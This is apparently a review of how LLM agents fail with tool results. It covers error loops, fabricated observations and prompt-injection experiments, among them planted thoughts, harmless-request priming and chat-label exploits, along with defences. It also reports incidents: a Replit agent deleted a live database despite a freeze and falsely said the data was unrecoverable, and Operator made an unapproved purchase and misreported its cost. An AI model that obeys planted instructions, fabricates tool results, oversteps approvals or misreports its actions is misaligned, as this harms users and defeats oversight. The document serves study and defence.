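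Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversations went on, which could be due to the length of the context or the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, and the errors must have caused this because the task and the number of turns stayed the same.

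A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous answer, even if that answer was wrong. A model that noticed an earlier mistake and gave the true total would therefore apparently be marked wrong. This can't explain much of the result, because without written reasoning even the largest models tested could not reliably add more than about six numbers at once, so they were very unlikely to be recomputing totals of 100 numbers.

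Larger models stayed accurate over longer runs, but increasing model size did not reduce self-conditioning. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but errors planted in that history still lowered their accuracy.

Training for reasoning removed the effect, at least in the Qwen3 family. These models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, without such training, did not remove the effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains a model to complete the task rather than to produce a likely continuation of the text. The scaffold also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have contributed. The reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers either, so the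 planted errors may not have affected their calculations.

All the words were still in the context, so a model could in principle work out the total without trusting any earlier answer. A working agent can't always ignore its past in this way. For example, an agent that has ordered the wrong coffee filter has to take that order into account.

When the researchers told Gemma 3 models to check their previous total before each update, accuracy improved in the early turns. But the checks filled the context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

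Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better. Gemma 3 12B lasted longer as the visible history got shorter, because it saw fewer of its old errors. This remedy suits a task in which the latest total contains everything the model needs, but an agent that still depends on an instruction from step 3 would lose that instruction once the step was no longer visible.

The experiment doesn't show whether the strongest models of 2026 are immune to errors in their own history, since its evidence on how reasoning models respond to planted errors comes from a single family released in 2025. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers newer reasoning models could add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, but a single turn contains no earlier answers for the model to condition on. Mouseli and Moayedi found that out-of-date notes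 misled Qwen3-8B even when it reasoned afresh, which is a reason to doubt that reasoning always protects an agent from its own history.

For more realistic tasks, only a rough estimate exists. Sinha and colleagues read failed agent transcripts that another team had annotated, looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (a test for general assistants), 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. In one example, an agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. But an agent may repeat a mistake simply because its original cause is still there.

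### How often agents repeat a call

Repeated tool calls are easier to study than errors in general, because a program can identify them without knowing the right answer. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, give a formal definition. Let $a_t$ be the tool call at step $t$ and $o_t$ the observation it returns, and let $\kappa$ remove differences in spacing and in the order of arguments. Each step then has a signature $x_t = (\kappa(a_t), o_t)$. Step $t$ is a loop failure if an earlier step has the same signature, that is, if

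$$x_t \in \{x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}\}$$

A run with at least one such step is a *looping run*. The observation must match the earlier one exactly, but the two calls can be many steps apart.

In one example, an agent had to count clusters of servers on a grid. It searched three times for an unvisited server and got the same coordinates each time, because it didn't mark that server as visited until later in the run.

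Chen and colleagues ran their main tests on CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. The agent had at most 30 turns on each of 300 tasks. It kept its full history in one condition, while in the other the scaffold compressed the history whenever it passed 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words), or 1,400 tokens for the Gemini models, whose runs were shorter. The scaffold kept the instructions and the six latest messages and had the same model summarize everything in between.

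| Model | Looping runs, full history | Looping runs, summarised history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 34.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 40.0% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3% | 34.3% |

Summarising the history clearly increased looping in most of these models, though not in Llama. The paper reports a 2.9-fold increase for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but this compares all of the model's full-history runs with only the summarised runs long enough to trigger compression, and longer runs have more chances to loop anyway. On the same tasks, the rate rose from 33.1% to 61.9%, a 1.9-fold increase.

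The limits were also very low. Commercial coding agents compress their history far less often, so these rates don't show how often such agents loop. They are better evidence of what happens after an agent loses its record of past actions.

### Missing records and ignored records

Chen and colleagues directly tested the effect of a missing record at 300 points where Qwen3-8B was about to act after a compression. They gave the model two versions of its history, one with its latest call and result and one without, and sampled eight next actions for each. The model repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

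This is strong evidence that the record of a call keeps the agent from immediately repeating it, since nothing else in the history changed. But the scaffold kept the six most recent messages, so it would not normally have removed the latest call. In a separate test at points where the agent had looped, deleting the record of the earlier call raised repetition from 15.3% to 43.3%. Replacing the full record with a one-line statement of the call and its result raised repetition only to 17.6%, so a summary can prevent most of the increase if it includes that information.

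Missing records explain only part of the looping. Under compression, 25.2% of Qwen3-8B's runs repeated a call that was still in the context word for word, and another 32.1% repeated only calls that a summary had replaced. The 25.2% is close to the 29.0% of runs that looped with the full history. Even without compression, the model sometimes fails to use the records in its context, and compression seems to add a second problem by replacing some of them with summaries.

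Loops remained common even with better record-keeping. Summaries with an explicit list of past actions still gave loop rates between 52.0% and 62.7%, and a memory that retrieved relevant older steps gave a rate of 42.7%. Clipping old rounds from the history gave the lowest rate, 37.0%, but it removed rounds in only 44% of runs, while the other methods compressed the history in nearly all runs.

Switching from greedy decoding (temperature zero) to random sampling at a temperature of 0.7 raised the loop rate from 57.3% to 63.3%, which further weakens Yao and colleagues' suggestion that greedy decoding causes the loops. The success rate also rose, from 25.1% to 29.3%, so the extra variety may have helped in some other way.

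In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) froze real agent runs just before a decision and asked different models for the next action. In one group of these snapshots, the history already contained repeated actions that the agent should have recognised and abandoned. A model judge then decided whether the proposed action ignored that history.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on 22.7% of the repetition snapshots, GPT-4o on 34.5% and Llama 3.1 70B on 59.1%. Size made little difference within the Qwen2.5 family, where the 7-billion-parameter model failed on 35.1% and the 72-billion-parameter model on 31.2%. These models are all from 2024 or early 2025. Across the whole benchmark, the judge agreed with human annotators only about 76% of the time. The researchers also chose moments where failure was likely, so the rates don't measure how often agents get stuck in ordinary runs. Still, the method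 is useful because a developer can turn one stuck run into a test and repeat it on every new model.

A result from robotics suggests that accurate feedback can help keep an agent stuck. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) had models open a lockbox, a puzzle with four moving parts, some of which block others. In a simulated version, GPT-4o received a description of the parts after each move, and the researchers sometimes reversed the reported outcome of that move. GPT-4o solved the puzzle within 20 steps in 23% of trials when the reports were accurate, and almost three times as often when 40% of them were false.

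Trials with repeated sequences of moves were also least common at that noise level, down by about a quarter from roughly 80%. A plausible explanation is that when a part won't move, an accurate report shows the agent the same state as before and gives it little reason to try something else, while a false report changes the context. The evidence for this is a correlation, however. False reports could have helped by sending the agent to different parts, which would also have reduced loops. Each noise level had only 30 trials, and "loop" here meant any sequence of three or more moves that occurred twice, whatever the agent observed.

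### Whether loops cause failure

Runs with loops fail more often. With summarised histories, 48% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's looping runs failed, compared with 12% of its loop-free runs. For Qwen3-8B the figures were 85% and 68%. But a hard task can cause both the loop and the failure, and a long run has more chances to loop and to fail.

Another measurement by Chen and colleagues supports this doubt. With full histories, Qwen3-8B's odds of failure were 1.6 times as high in runs with a loop as in runs without one, and 2.0 times as high in runs where the agent repeated a call and received *new* information. Those repeats weren't wasted, so their link with failure probably reflects the kind of task that requires repeated checking.

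A better test is to reduce looping and see whether success improves. Chen and colleagues did this with a training method that needs no correct answers. Whenever an agent looped and later did something else, they saved the history before the loop, $x$, with a bad and a good next action. The bad action, $y^-$, was the repeated call, and the good action, $y^+$, was the first later action that was neither a loop nor the same call. In the server example, the bad action was the repeated search and the good action was marking the server.

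They then applied *direct preference optimisation*, which adjusts a model so that it favours the good action over the bad one more strongly than the original model did. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the original, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how strongly the training penalises departures from the original. Qwen3-8B trained on 8,000 such pairs, most of them from runs that had failed. The table shows results with summarised histories.

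| Model | Source of training pairs | Looping runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Its own CodeGym runs | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Its own CodeGym runs | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Its own CodeGym runs | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Its own CodeGym runs | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B's CodeGym runs | 42.9% → 9.3% | 45.1% → 44.3% |
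| Qwen3-8B | Other environments only | 57.3% → 55.3% | 25.1% → 31.3% |

For Qwen3-8B, loops were apparently more a symptom of failure than a cause. Training removed most of them and cut the average run from 15.0 steps to 4.7, but the success rate hardly changed. On the 164 tasks that the trained model answered fastest, it solved 30.1% in an average of 2.7 steps. The original model solved the same share of those tasks in an average of 13.0 steps, so the extra steps did not help it solve more.

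Summarising had lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's success rate from 46.7% to 37.7%. The training recovered seven of those nine points, which is consistent with loops having prevented some successes. A larger model may benefit more from a step no longer spent in a loop because it is more likely to use that step productively.

The last two rows of the table give reason to doubt that fewer loops explain the whole gain. Qwen3-14B looped less after training on the smaller model's pairs than after training on its own, but its success rate did not improve. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose six percentage points after training on pairs collected in other environments, though it looped almost as often as before. Each percentage point is only three tasks, so some of these differences may be chance, but together they suggest that success also depends on what else the training teaches.

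An agent can also avoid loops by giving up sooner. Chen and colleagues gave the original and trained versions of Qwen3-8B the same 250 histories, each ending just before a loop. Training reduced the share of repeated calls from 15.6% to 6.0%, but the model still chose the recorded way out in only about 20% of runs. It submitted a final answer in 24.0% of runs, up from 3.6%. With a higher learning rate, looping fell to 0.7%, but the agent took only 1.6 steps per task and its success rate fell to 19.3%.

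Shorter runs don't account for the whole reduction, because the looping share also fell among runs of 11 to 20 steps, from 69.1% to 29.2%. Since a model that stops immediately never loops, a developer who tracks the loop rate should also track success and run length.

### Why blocking a repeated call is not enough

Chen and colleagues tested a scaffold that blocked duplicate calls and returned the earlier result with a warning. With the blocker, loops appeared among the calls that ran in only 5.7% of tasks. But in 71.3% of tasks, Qwen3-8B still *proposed* a call it had already run, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. Its success rate and number of steps barely changed.

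The blocker acts after the model has chosen a call and does not change the model's parameters. It returns the same result that did not change what the agent did before, with only a warning added. Blocking saved no tokens because the model still has to generate each blocked call in full. Training changed which calls the model chose, and the trained model proposed a duplicate in only 13.6% of tasks. With both training and blocking, 1.3% of tasks contained an executed loop.

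Some duplicate calls are worth making. In the original model's runs, about 30% of repeated calls returned something new, often because the agent had changed the environment since the earlier call. A rule that blocks every repeat would leave the agent with an outdated result in those cases.

Other interventions during the run did no better. Reminding a stuck agent that it was repeating itself left the loop rate at 58.7%, and asking the agent to criticise its own behaviour left the rate at 55.3%. Ending the run as soon as a detector judged the agent stuck lowered the success rate from 25.1% to 21.7%, presumably because some of those agents would have recovered.

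### Which loops the code reveals

Developers can find one kind of loop before the agent runs. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched source code for *infinite agentic loops*, which are cycles of model calls, tool calls or handovers between agents that have no effective limit. Their program, IAL-Scan, first translates a project's Python code into a common description of its calls, loops, retries and limits. It needs this step because many agent frameworks create cycles through configuration, without a visible loop in the code.

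IAL-Scan then builds a graph of these parts and looks for cycles that can be reached at runtime and either cost money or keep adding to the agent's stored state. For each cycle, it checks whether a limit covers the whole path. A cap on one agent's turns doesn't count if an outer loop can keep restarting that agent. An exit that requires a particular output from the model doesn't count either, since the model may never produce it. Finally, a language model filters out likely false alarms.

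An analysis of 6,549 public agent projects produced 340 candidates, which a filter reduced to 74. Manual review confirmed 68 of these, in 47 projects. The other six were real cycles, but they had limits that the program failed to detect, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

The reviewers confirmed cases by finding no reliable limit in the code, not by watching an agent run forever. The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned. This is a minimum, because Hou and colleagues found seven more cases by reviewing the alerts of two other AI-based searches, and all three methods may have missed others. The filter was also inconsistent, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed cases in three runs on the same candidates.

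One confirmed case of unlimited retries was in an NVIDIA example of a customer-service assistant. If the model returned an empty answer, the code added a message asking for a real output and tried again, so every failed attempt made the context longer. Even if nobody notices this problem until the bill arrives, a developer can find it at design time by reading the code.

Hou and colleagues exclude cases where an agent fails to make progress but nothing in the code shows it. The CodeGym agents are one such case. Their scaffold stopped every run after 30 turns, so a checker would find no infinite loop, yet Qwen3-8B repeated itself in more than half of its runs with summarised histories. A developer can confirm that a limit exists before running the agent, but has to run it to find out how many of the allowed steps it wastes.

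## Experiments with false, faulty and hostile tool results

An observation may contain text written by anyone, and the model receives it in the same stream as its instructions. Database software avoids a similar problem by passing commands and data separately, so it never runs a customer's name as a command. A language model has only labels in its context that mark which text came from the user and which from a tool. It has learned to treat the two differently, but nothing guarantees that it will.

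The coffee-filter agent searches the catalogue so that the reply can affect its next action. But an error message, a wrong price, or an instruction that a dishonest supplier has put in a product description can affect that action in the same way as "F-20, fits K200". Sometimes the model writes the reply itself instead of getting it from the catalogue.

### Invented observations

In the original text format, the exemplars show complete cycles, in which a line that begins "Action:" comes before one that begins "Observation:". A model that continues this pattern has no reason to stop after the action. The likeliest next line is an observation, so the model writes one. In the notation of the trajectory formula, the context then receives

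$$\tilde{o}_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_t, \hat{a}_t) \quad \text{instead of} \quad o_{t+1} \sim E(\cdot \mid h_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

The invented result therefore reflects only what the model expects.

Scaffolds usually keep the model from writing its own tool results by setting a *stop sequence*, a string at which the software that runs the model ends the output. If the stop sequence is "Observation:", the output ends after the model's action, the scaffold runs the tool, and the model receives the real result on the next call.

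A model can make up tool results even when a stop sequence is set. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collects public bug reports from agent projects. One describes a model that ignored the stop sequence and made up the tool's response, and another a model that claimed to have data without calling the tool. The serving software is supposed to enforce the stop sequence, so the first failure may be its fault rather than the model's.

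In *Agent does not actually invoke tools*, the GitHub user redvelvets documented a whole run of this kind in CrewAI, a framework for building agents. Asked to research AI in healthcare, the agent wrote three searches, three summaries of search results and a final report, but the search tool's code never ran. The transcript looked like a normal ReAct run, and only the missing entries in the tool's logs revealed the failure.

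A stop sequence also doesn't help if the model skips the observation and goes straight to its answer. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, in a text-format ReAct loop. The scaffold had no stop sequence. When one output contained both an action and a final answer, the scaffold accepted the answer and never ran the action. Depending on the model, agents reported tool results without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs. Gurram attributes this largely to the scaffold's rule for such outputs, which a developer could find by reading the code.

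Ordinary scoring can miss the problem. On the same 306 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% when a program looked for words from the reference answer, but 5.6% when a stricter program checked the tool calls and the reported values. In eight of the 85 runs that both human annotators and the stricter program judged, the annotators accepted a plausible result even though no tool had run.

Stop sequences are becoming less available. OpenAI's *Module*, a reference page for programmers, lists them as unsupported on o3 and o4-mini, and a user in the forum thread *Does gpt 5.4 not support "stop" sequences with the chat.completions api?* reports that GPT-5.4 rejects them too. These models have a built-in format for tool requests, which reduces the need for stop sequences. But a developer who runs an old text-format agent on a newer model has to make the scaffold discard everything after the first action.

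### Tool calls based on false assumptions

An agent can also call a real tool on the basis of something untrue, for example by opening a file that doesn't exist. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, studied this in coding agents. They write $\phi(a)$ for the conditions that an action $a$ takes for granted and $s$ for the state of the files and software just before it. The action's false assumptions are then

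$$H(a,s) = \{\,p \in \phi(a) : p \text{ is false in } s\,\}$$

In one example, an agent tried to import "env" from a module that offered only "Env". The researchers call any action with at least one false assumption *hallucinated tool use*. This is a broad use of "hallucinated", since it could include a quick guess that the agent makes to test an assumption.

Shan and colleagues found such calls in 43.9% of 4,398 SWE-agent trajectories. The calls occurred in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. The overall figure depends on the sample, which contained about four failed runs for every successful one.

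The gap in false assumptions between failed and successful runs comes mostly from their length. Failed runs averaged about 30 actions and successful ones about 16. The rates per action were much closer, at 8.2% and 6.2%. More than 85% of the false assumptions were about files and folders or the contents of Python packages.

Most of these errors are recoverable because the environment returns an error message, which corrects the agent's understanding of the environment. The researchers could trace what happened after about half of the false calls, those made outside the agent's file editor. The agent recovered in about 70% of these episodes, after a median of three steps. In the other 30.3%, it never retried the call, continued for a median of 18 steps and failed the task. Invented observations are harder to recover from because no error message follows them.

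The researchers also built a program that checks an action's assumptions against the files just before the action runs. 94% of its warnings were right, and its other scores imply that it caught about 72% of the false calls. In a live test on 79 tasks, it cut running time by 15.8% and token use by 11.8%, but the agent solved about as many tasks as before. False assumptions therefore seem to waste an agent's time more than they cause it to fail, much as loops did for Qwen3-8B.

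### Tools that return errors

AgentRobustBench tests how models handle faulty tools. It changes 199 tasks, each requiring a tool call, in 22 ways based on bug reports or earlier studies. It covers 21 models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, but most are open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

Typos in the request and rewording of the request or tool descriptions lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Adding tools with duplicate names or similar functions usually lowered it by 10 to 20 points. Misleading names and descriptions reduced accuracy by about 40 points, and errors returned by the tool reduced it by about 30. The drops were not reliably smaller for larger models.

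The 40-point drop overstates the danger. For o4-mini, four of the six kinds of misleading description lowered the score by only 10 to 16 points, while the two that abbreviated a tool's name lowered it by about 60. In the paper's example of an abbreviated name, a user asks for the capital of Brazil. The model scores zero for calling the original tool, "country_info.capital", instead of a new one called "cou_info.cap", though a user would probably not mind.

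To test how agents respond to returned errors, the benchmark intercepted the agent's first call, returned one of six error messages, and gave credit only if the next output contained the correct call. The table shows accuracy in percent for o4-mini and for three versions of Qwen2.5-3B: before tool training, after reinforcement learning on clean examples, and after the same training on altered examples.

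| What the tool returned | o4-mini | Qwen2.5-3B, before tool training | Clean training | Varied training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 70.9 | 60.8 | 63.8 | 64.3 |
| Unreadable result | 66.8 | 54.3 | 56.8 | 59.3 |
| Timeout | 62.3 | 54.3 | 47.7 | 54.8 |
| Server error | 61.3 | 39.7 | 33.7 | 47.2 |
| Result in an unexpected format | 52.3 | 35.7 | 38.2 | 45.2 |
| Too many requests | 7.0 | 19.1 | 7.0 | 19.1 |
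| Credentials rejected | 9.5 | 19.6 | 10.6 | 21.6 |
| Average of the six errors | 43.2 | 37.1 | 32.3 | 41.2 |

Most of o4-mini's losses came from the last two errors. When a service rejects an agent's credentials as invalid or expired, repeating the call is unlikely to help. Telling the user may be the best response, but the benchmark scores that as a failure. On the other four errors, o4-mini lost about 10 points on average.

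Training on varied faults helped, mostly by avoiding the fragility that clean training had added. The altered examples had typing errors, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions, but none of the six error messages. Compared with clean training, they reduced the average loss from returned errors from 31.5 to 23.1 points, which the paper describes as closing about 27% of the gap. But the model had lost only 23.7 points before any tool training, 0.6 more than after varied training. A version that learned by imitating clean examples, without reinforcement learning, did far worse and made the correct call after an error only about 2% of the time.

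Zhou, Yuan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model retrying more often. After varied training, it stopped without a tool call in about 240 of the 1,194 error tests, down from 380, while wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462. Outside the benchmark, retrying more is not always better. For example, if the coffee-filter agent's order tool times out after it has recorded the order, calling it again orders a second filter.

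The benchmark allows only one recovery attempt, so it provides little evidence about long runs. In a small extra test with the clean-trained model, the timeout could recur up to three times, and successful recovery fell from 47.7% to 14.6%.

### Tools that return wrong or empty results

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, compared explicit errors with correctly formatted results that contained a plausible wrong value. Agents treated the explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of trials and the wrong values in 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so some of the 58.8% may reflect general suspicion rather than detection of the wrong value.

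Gurram paired runs of the same task and model to measure the effect of a hidden fault. In one run of each pair, the scaffold secretly changed one argument of the agent's first tool call, for example by requesting Manchester's weather instead of London's. The agent then received a genuine result for the wrong question. Across 1,085 pairs, the change raised the rate of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. Among pairs where every call in the altered run executed without an error, the rate rose by 44.7 percentage points. A group of model judges that checked the answers against short task descriptions found an overall increase of only 2.5 points, so an ordinary evaluation could have missed most of the effect.

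The pairing makes this good evidence that a single false observation causes wrong answers, though not that interleaving makes agents more gullible.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) suggests that this is a general weakness in how agents read results. When the researchers made tools fail, between 6% and 26% of runs ended with the agent confidently stating a result it had never obtained. The error began when the agent first read and accepted the faulty data, before it had retried anything or drifted from its goal. A second model that checked the agent's work against the tools' actual outputs reduced these fabrications.

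Changing the prompt can also reduce fabrication. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents made a correct call and reached the tool but got back nothing usable, and some stated an exact value anyway. Adding one sentence to the prompt cut dishonest answers by about a factor of ten, and the same sentence worked in three other scaffolds. The instructions that worked named something the model could do instead of answering. A warning to be careful with tool output leaves the model with a question to answer and no permitted way to decline.

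### Planted instructions and planted thoughts

In *indirect prompt injection*, a third party plants instructions in material the agent reads through a tool. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Breaking ReAct Agents*, using ReAct agents that ran on four models, all now old. In 510 cases, the planted text asked for one harmful action, such as a money transfer. They then put a harmless request, such as a simple sum, before the harmful one. In a further test, they wrote the intention to carry out the planted request directly into the agent's thought. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

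| Condition | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o mini | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 30.3 | 70.5 | 57.5 | 9.3 | 41.9 |
| Harmless request first | 66.2 | 91.6 | 93.8 | 54.1 | 76.4 |
| Harmful request, with the intention planted in the thought | 98.3 | 77.6 | 79.7 | 95.4 | 87.8 |

The paper's text says that planting the thought produced success rates "above 83%", but its own table shows lower rates for both Llama models.

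GPT-4o mini simulated the tools' replies, so no money moved, and an attack counted as successful when the agent produced the harmful call with the right details. The success rates exclude runs in which the agent's output was invalid. The average share of valid outputs rose from 71.8% with the harmful request alone to 90.1% with a harmless request first, although Nakash and colleagues describe it as stable. Counting invalid outputs as failed attacks would give mean success rates of roughly 27% without the harmless request and 69% with it, a bigger difference than the reported rates show.

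The researchers inferred from the planted thoughts that a ReAct agent judges safety mainly while it writes its thought and seldom reconsiders afterwards. GPT-4o mini's results fit this well. It resisted nine in ten plain attacks, but once its thought contained the intention to carry out the attack, it nearly always did so. In their transplant experiments, Okcu and colleagues, and Mouseli and Moayedi, also found that agents mostly follow a plan that someone else has written into their reasoning.

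The Llama models fit this pattern less well, because a harmless request raised the attack's success rate more than a planted intention did, even though it left the models free to write their own thoughts. In another condition, the researchers combined a harmless calculation with a planted thought that mentioned only the calculation, not the harmful action. The mean success rate was 93.0%, compared with 81.8% without the planted thought. Getting the agent to start following the attacker's requests may matter as much as getting it to skip a safety check. Some agents also expressed doubts in their thoughts but still carried out the request.

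The study also doesn't show that ReAct agents are more vulnerable than others, because all the agents it tested wrote out their thoughts. Reasoning models may not make their decisions in the written thought. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) compared models' refusals with and without reasoning and found that 70% to 97% of prompts got the same decision either way. Reasoning mostly made a model more compliant or more cautious overall, without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The prompts were direct user requests, so the result may not apply to text that arrives through a tool.

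### Reflection as a defence

If safety depends on the thought, a defender can check the thought before the agent acts on it. Nakash and colleagues tried three versions of this check. In the first, the prompt told the agent to reflect on safety after each thought. In the other two, a separate model read the thought, looking for signs of hesitation in one version and for anything unsafe in the other. The table gives means over the four models. The false alarms come from a test on 1,000 harmless thoughts written by GPT-4o.

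| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, harmful request alone | Attacks that succeeded, harmless sum first | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 81.8% | – |
| The agent reflects | 37.6% | 80.3% | 0% |
| Separate check for hesitation | 34.3% | 69.8% | 0% |
| Separate check for safety | 3.9% | 6.5% | 16% |

The only defence that stopped most attacks also flagged about one harmless thought in six. If an agent reads ten tool results in a run and each following thought has an independent 16% chance of being wrongly flagged, 83% of harmless runs will contain at least one false alarm. People reviewing that many warnings may start approving them without looking. The false-alarm rate in practice could be higher or lower, because the test thoughts did not come from agents performing tasks.

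A separate check also needs access to the agent's thought, which developers can no longer see in full on current Claude models. Later work trains the agent's model to reflect instead. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), a stronger model writes an example thought for each step of a run, restating the user's goal, pointing out any planted instruction and comparing the right action with worse ones. The agent's model then learns from these examples.

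### Current models

The weakness persists in 2026, though its severity varies greatly with the model and the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and hide it from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. A model's family and training predicted its resistance better than its general ability did.

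These rates are per attempt, and an attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them at a 0.5% success rate would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Comparing these rates with the 41.9% from 2024 doesn't measure progress, because the tasks, the attacks and the definition of success all differ.

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, found higher rates of compromise. A model judge counted 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, and a stricter automatic check counted 15.4%. GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as a legitimate part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's request. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who checks only whether the task was done could easily miss the attack.

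Some of the difference in success rates between attacks may come from how the scaffold labels text. In *LivePI* (2026), instructions planted in group-chat messages succeeded against every model tested, while those in emails succeeded in 2% to 20% of cases. The scaffold gave other people's chat messages the same label as the user's own messages, but labelled tool outputs as tool results. Confirming this explanation would require sending identical text under both labels. A developer can find this flaw by checking the scaffold's code.

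Planted thoughts also still work on some models. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) tested two large open models in ReAct-style agents with real tools on an isolated network. Unlike Nakash and colleagues, they had no access to the agent's own thoughts. Their planted text imitated a model's reasoning and reached the agent in a document. In the most successful conditions, MiniMax-M2.5 carried out one harmful task in 42% of 50 runs and another in 50%. GLM-5.2's highest rates on the same tasks were 16% and 2%.

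Ordinary planted requests for the same actions failed in all 400 runs. The researchers used only one such request per task, so this doesn't show that either model resists plain injection in general. Still, a test using only these requests would have passed MiniMax-M2.5 as safe. MiniMax-M2.5 almost always told the user about the ordinary requests, but in the conditions where the imitation thoughts worked best, it left them out of its final answer in about 70% of runs.

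## Reports of failures in deployed agents

Researchers choose the faults they inject, so experiments can miss failures they didn't think to test. Incident reports reveal some of these failures because they describe agents that went wrong while handling real money, data and systems. However, most reports come from an interested party, and few include the agent's thoughts.

### Replit's deleted database

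In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the app's live database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 on companies.

Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters to stop making changes. According to Analytics India Magazine, an instruction file also forbade changes without explicit permission. The agent queried the database, got empty results and ran a command that destroyed the data. By its own later account, it had taken the database to be empty, assumed the command would be safe and run it without asking.

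The agent then told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it anyway. The Stack notes that Replit's introductory guide already described a rollback that also reversed changes to the database. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it probably produced a plausible answer to a question it couldn't look up.

Inspecting the set-up could have revealed two of the causes. The app used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised. The freeze existed only as text in the agent's context, because Replit had no way to enforce it. After the incident, Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically. This separation would have protected the live data whatever the agent concluded from an empty result.

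Neither flaw explains why the agent followed an empty result with a destructive command. To discover this behavior beforehand, a tester would have had to declare a freeze, make the queries return nothing and watch what the agent did next.

### Operator's unapproved purchase

According to OpenAI, its early 2025 agent Operator used a web browser by reading screenshots and controlling a mouse and keyboard. In *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025), Geoffrey Fowler recounts asking Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He also logged it into grocery delivery services, which gave it access to the credit cards saved there.

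Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said Operator could add more eggs to check the final price. Instead, it switched to Instacart, found a dozen for $13.19 and bought them while Fowler was away from his computer. With delivery, fees and a tip, they cost $31.43. Operator reported a total of $19.68, and Fowler learned of the purchase from his credit card app.

OpenAI's safety rules, quoted by Futurism, said that Operator should ask for approval before submitting an order. The company told the Post that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and improving the detection of ambiguous cases in which the model should ask. This suggests that the model decided, at least in part, when the rule applied.

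A stop enforced by the scaffold would have been safer, but it is harder to build for an agent that works through mouse clicks. A scaffold can easily block a tool that only places orders, but it can't distinguish a click that spends money from any other click unless it also interprets the page. Denying the agent access to the saved cards would have been simpler.

Fowler's account doesn't include Operator's reasoning at the moment of purchase. His remark about adding eggs may have turned a search into a shopping task, but that is a guess. The wrong total looks more like an ordinary perception error, since the checkout page probably obscured some of the fees. Operator made a similar mistake with an internet plan, reading a saving of $13 a month as a price of $13.

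### Claude models in real systems

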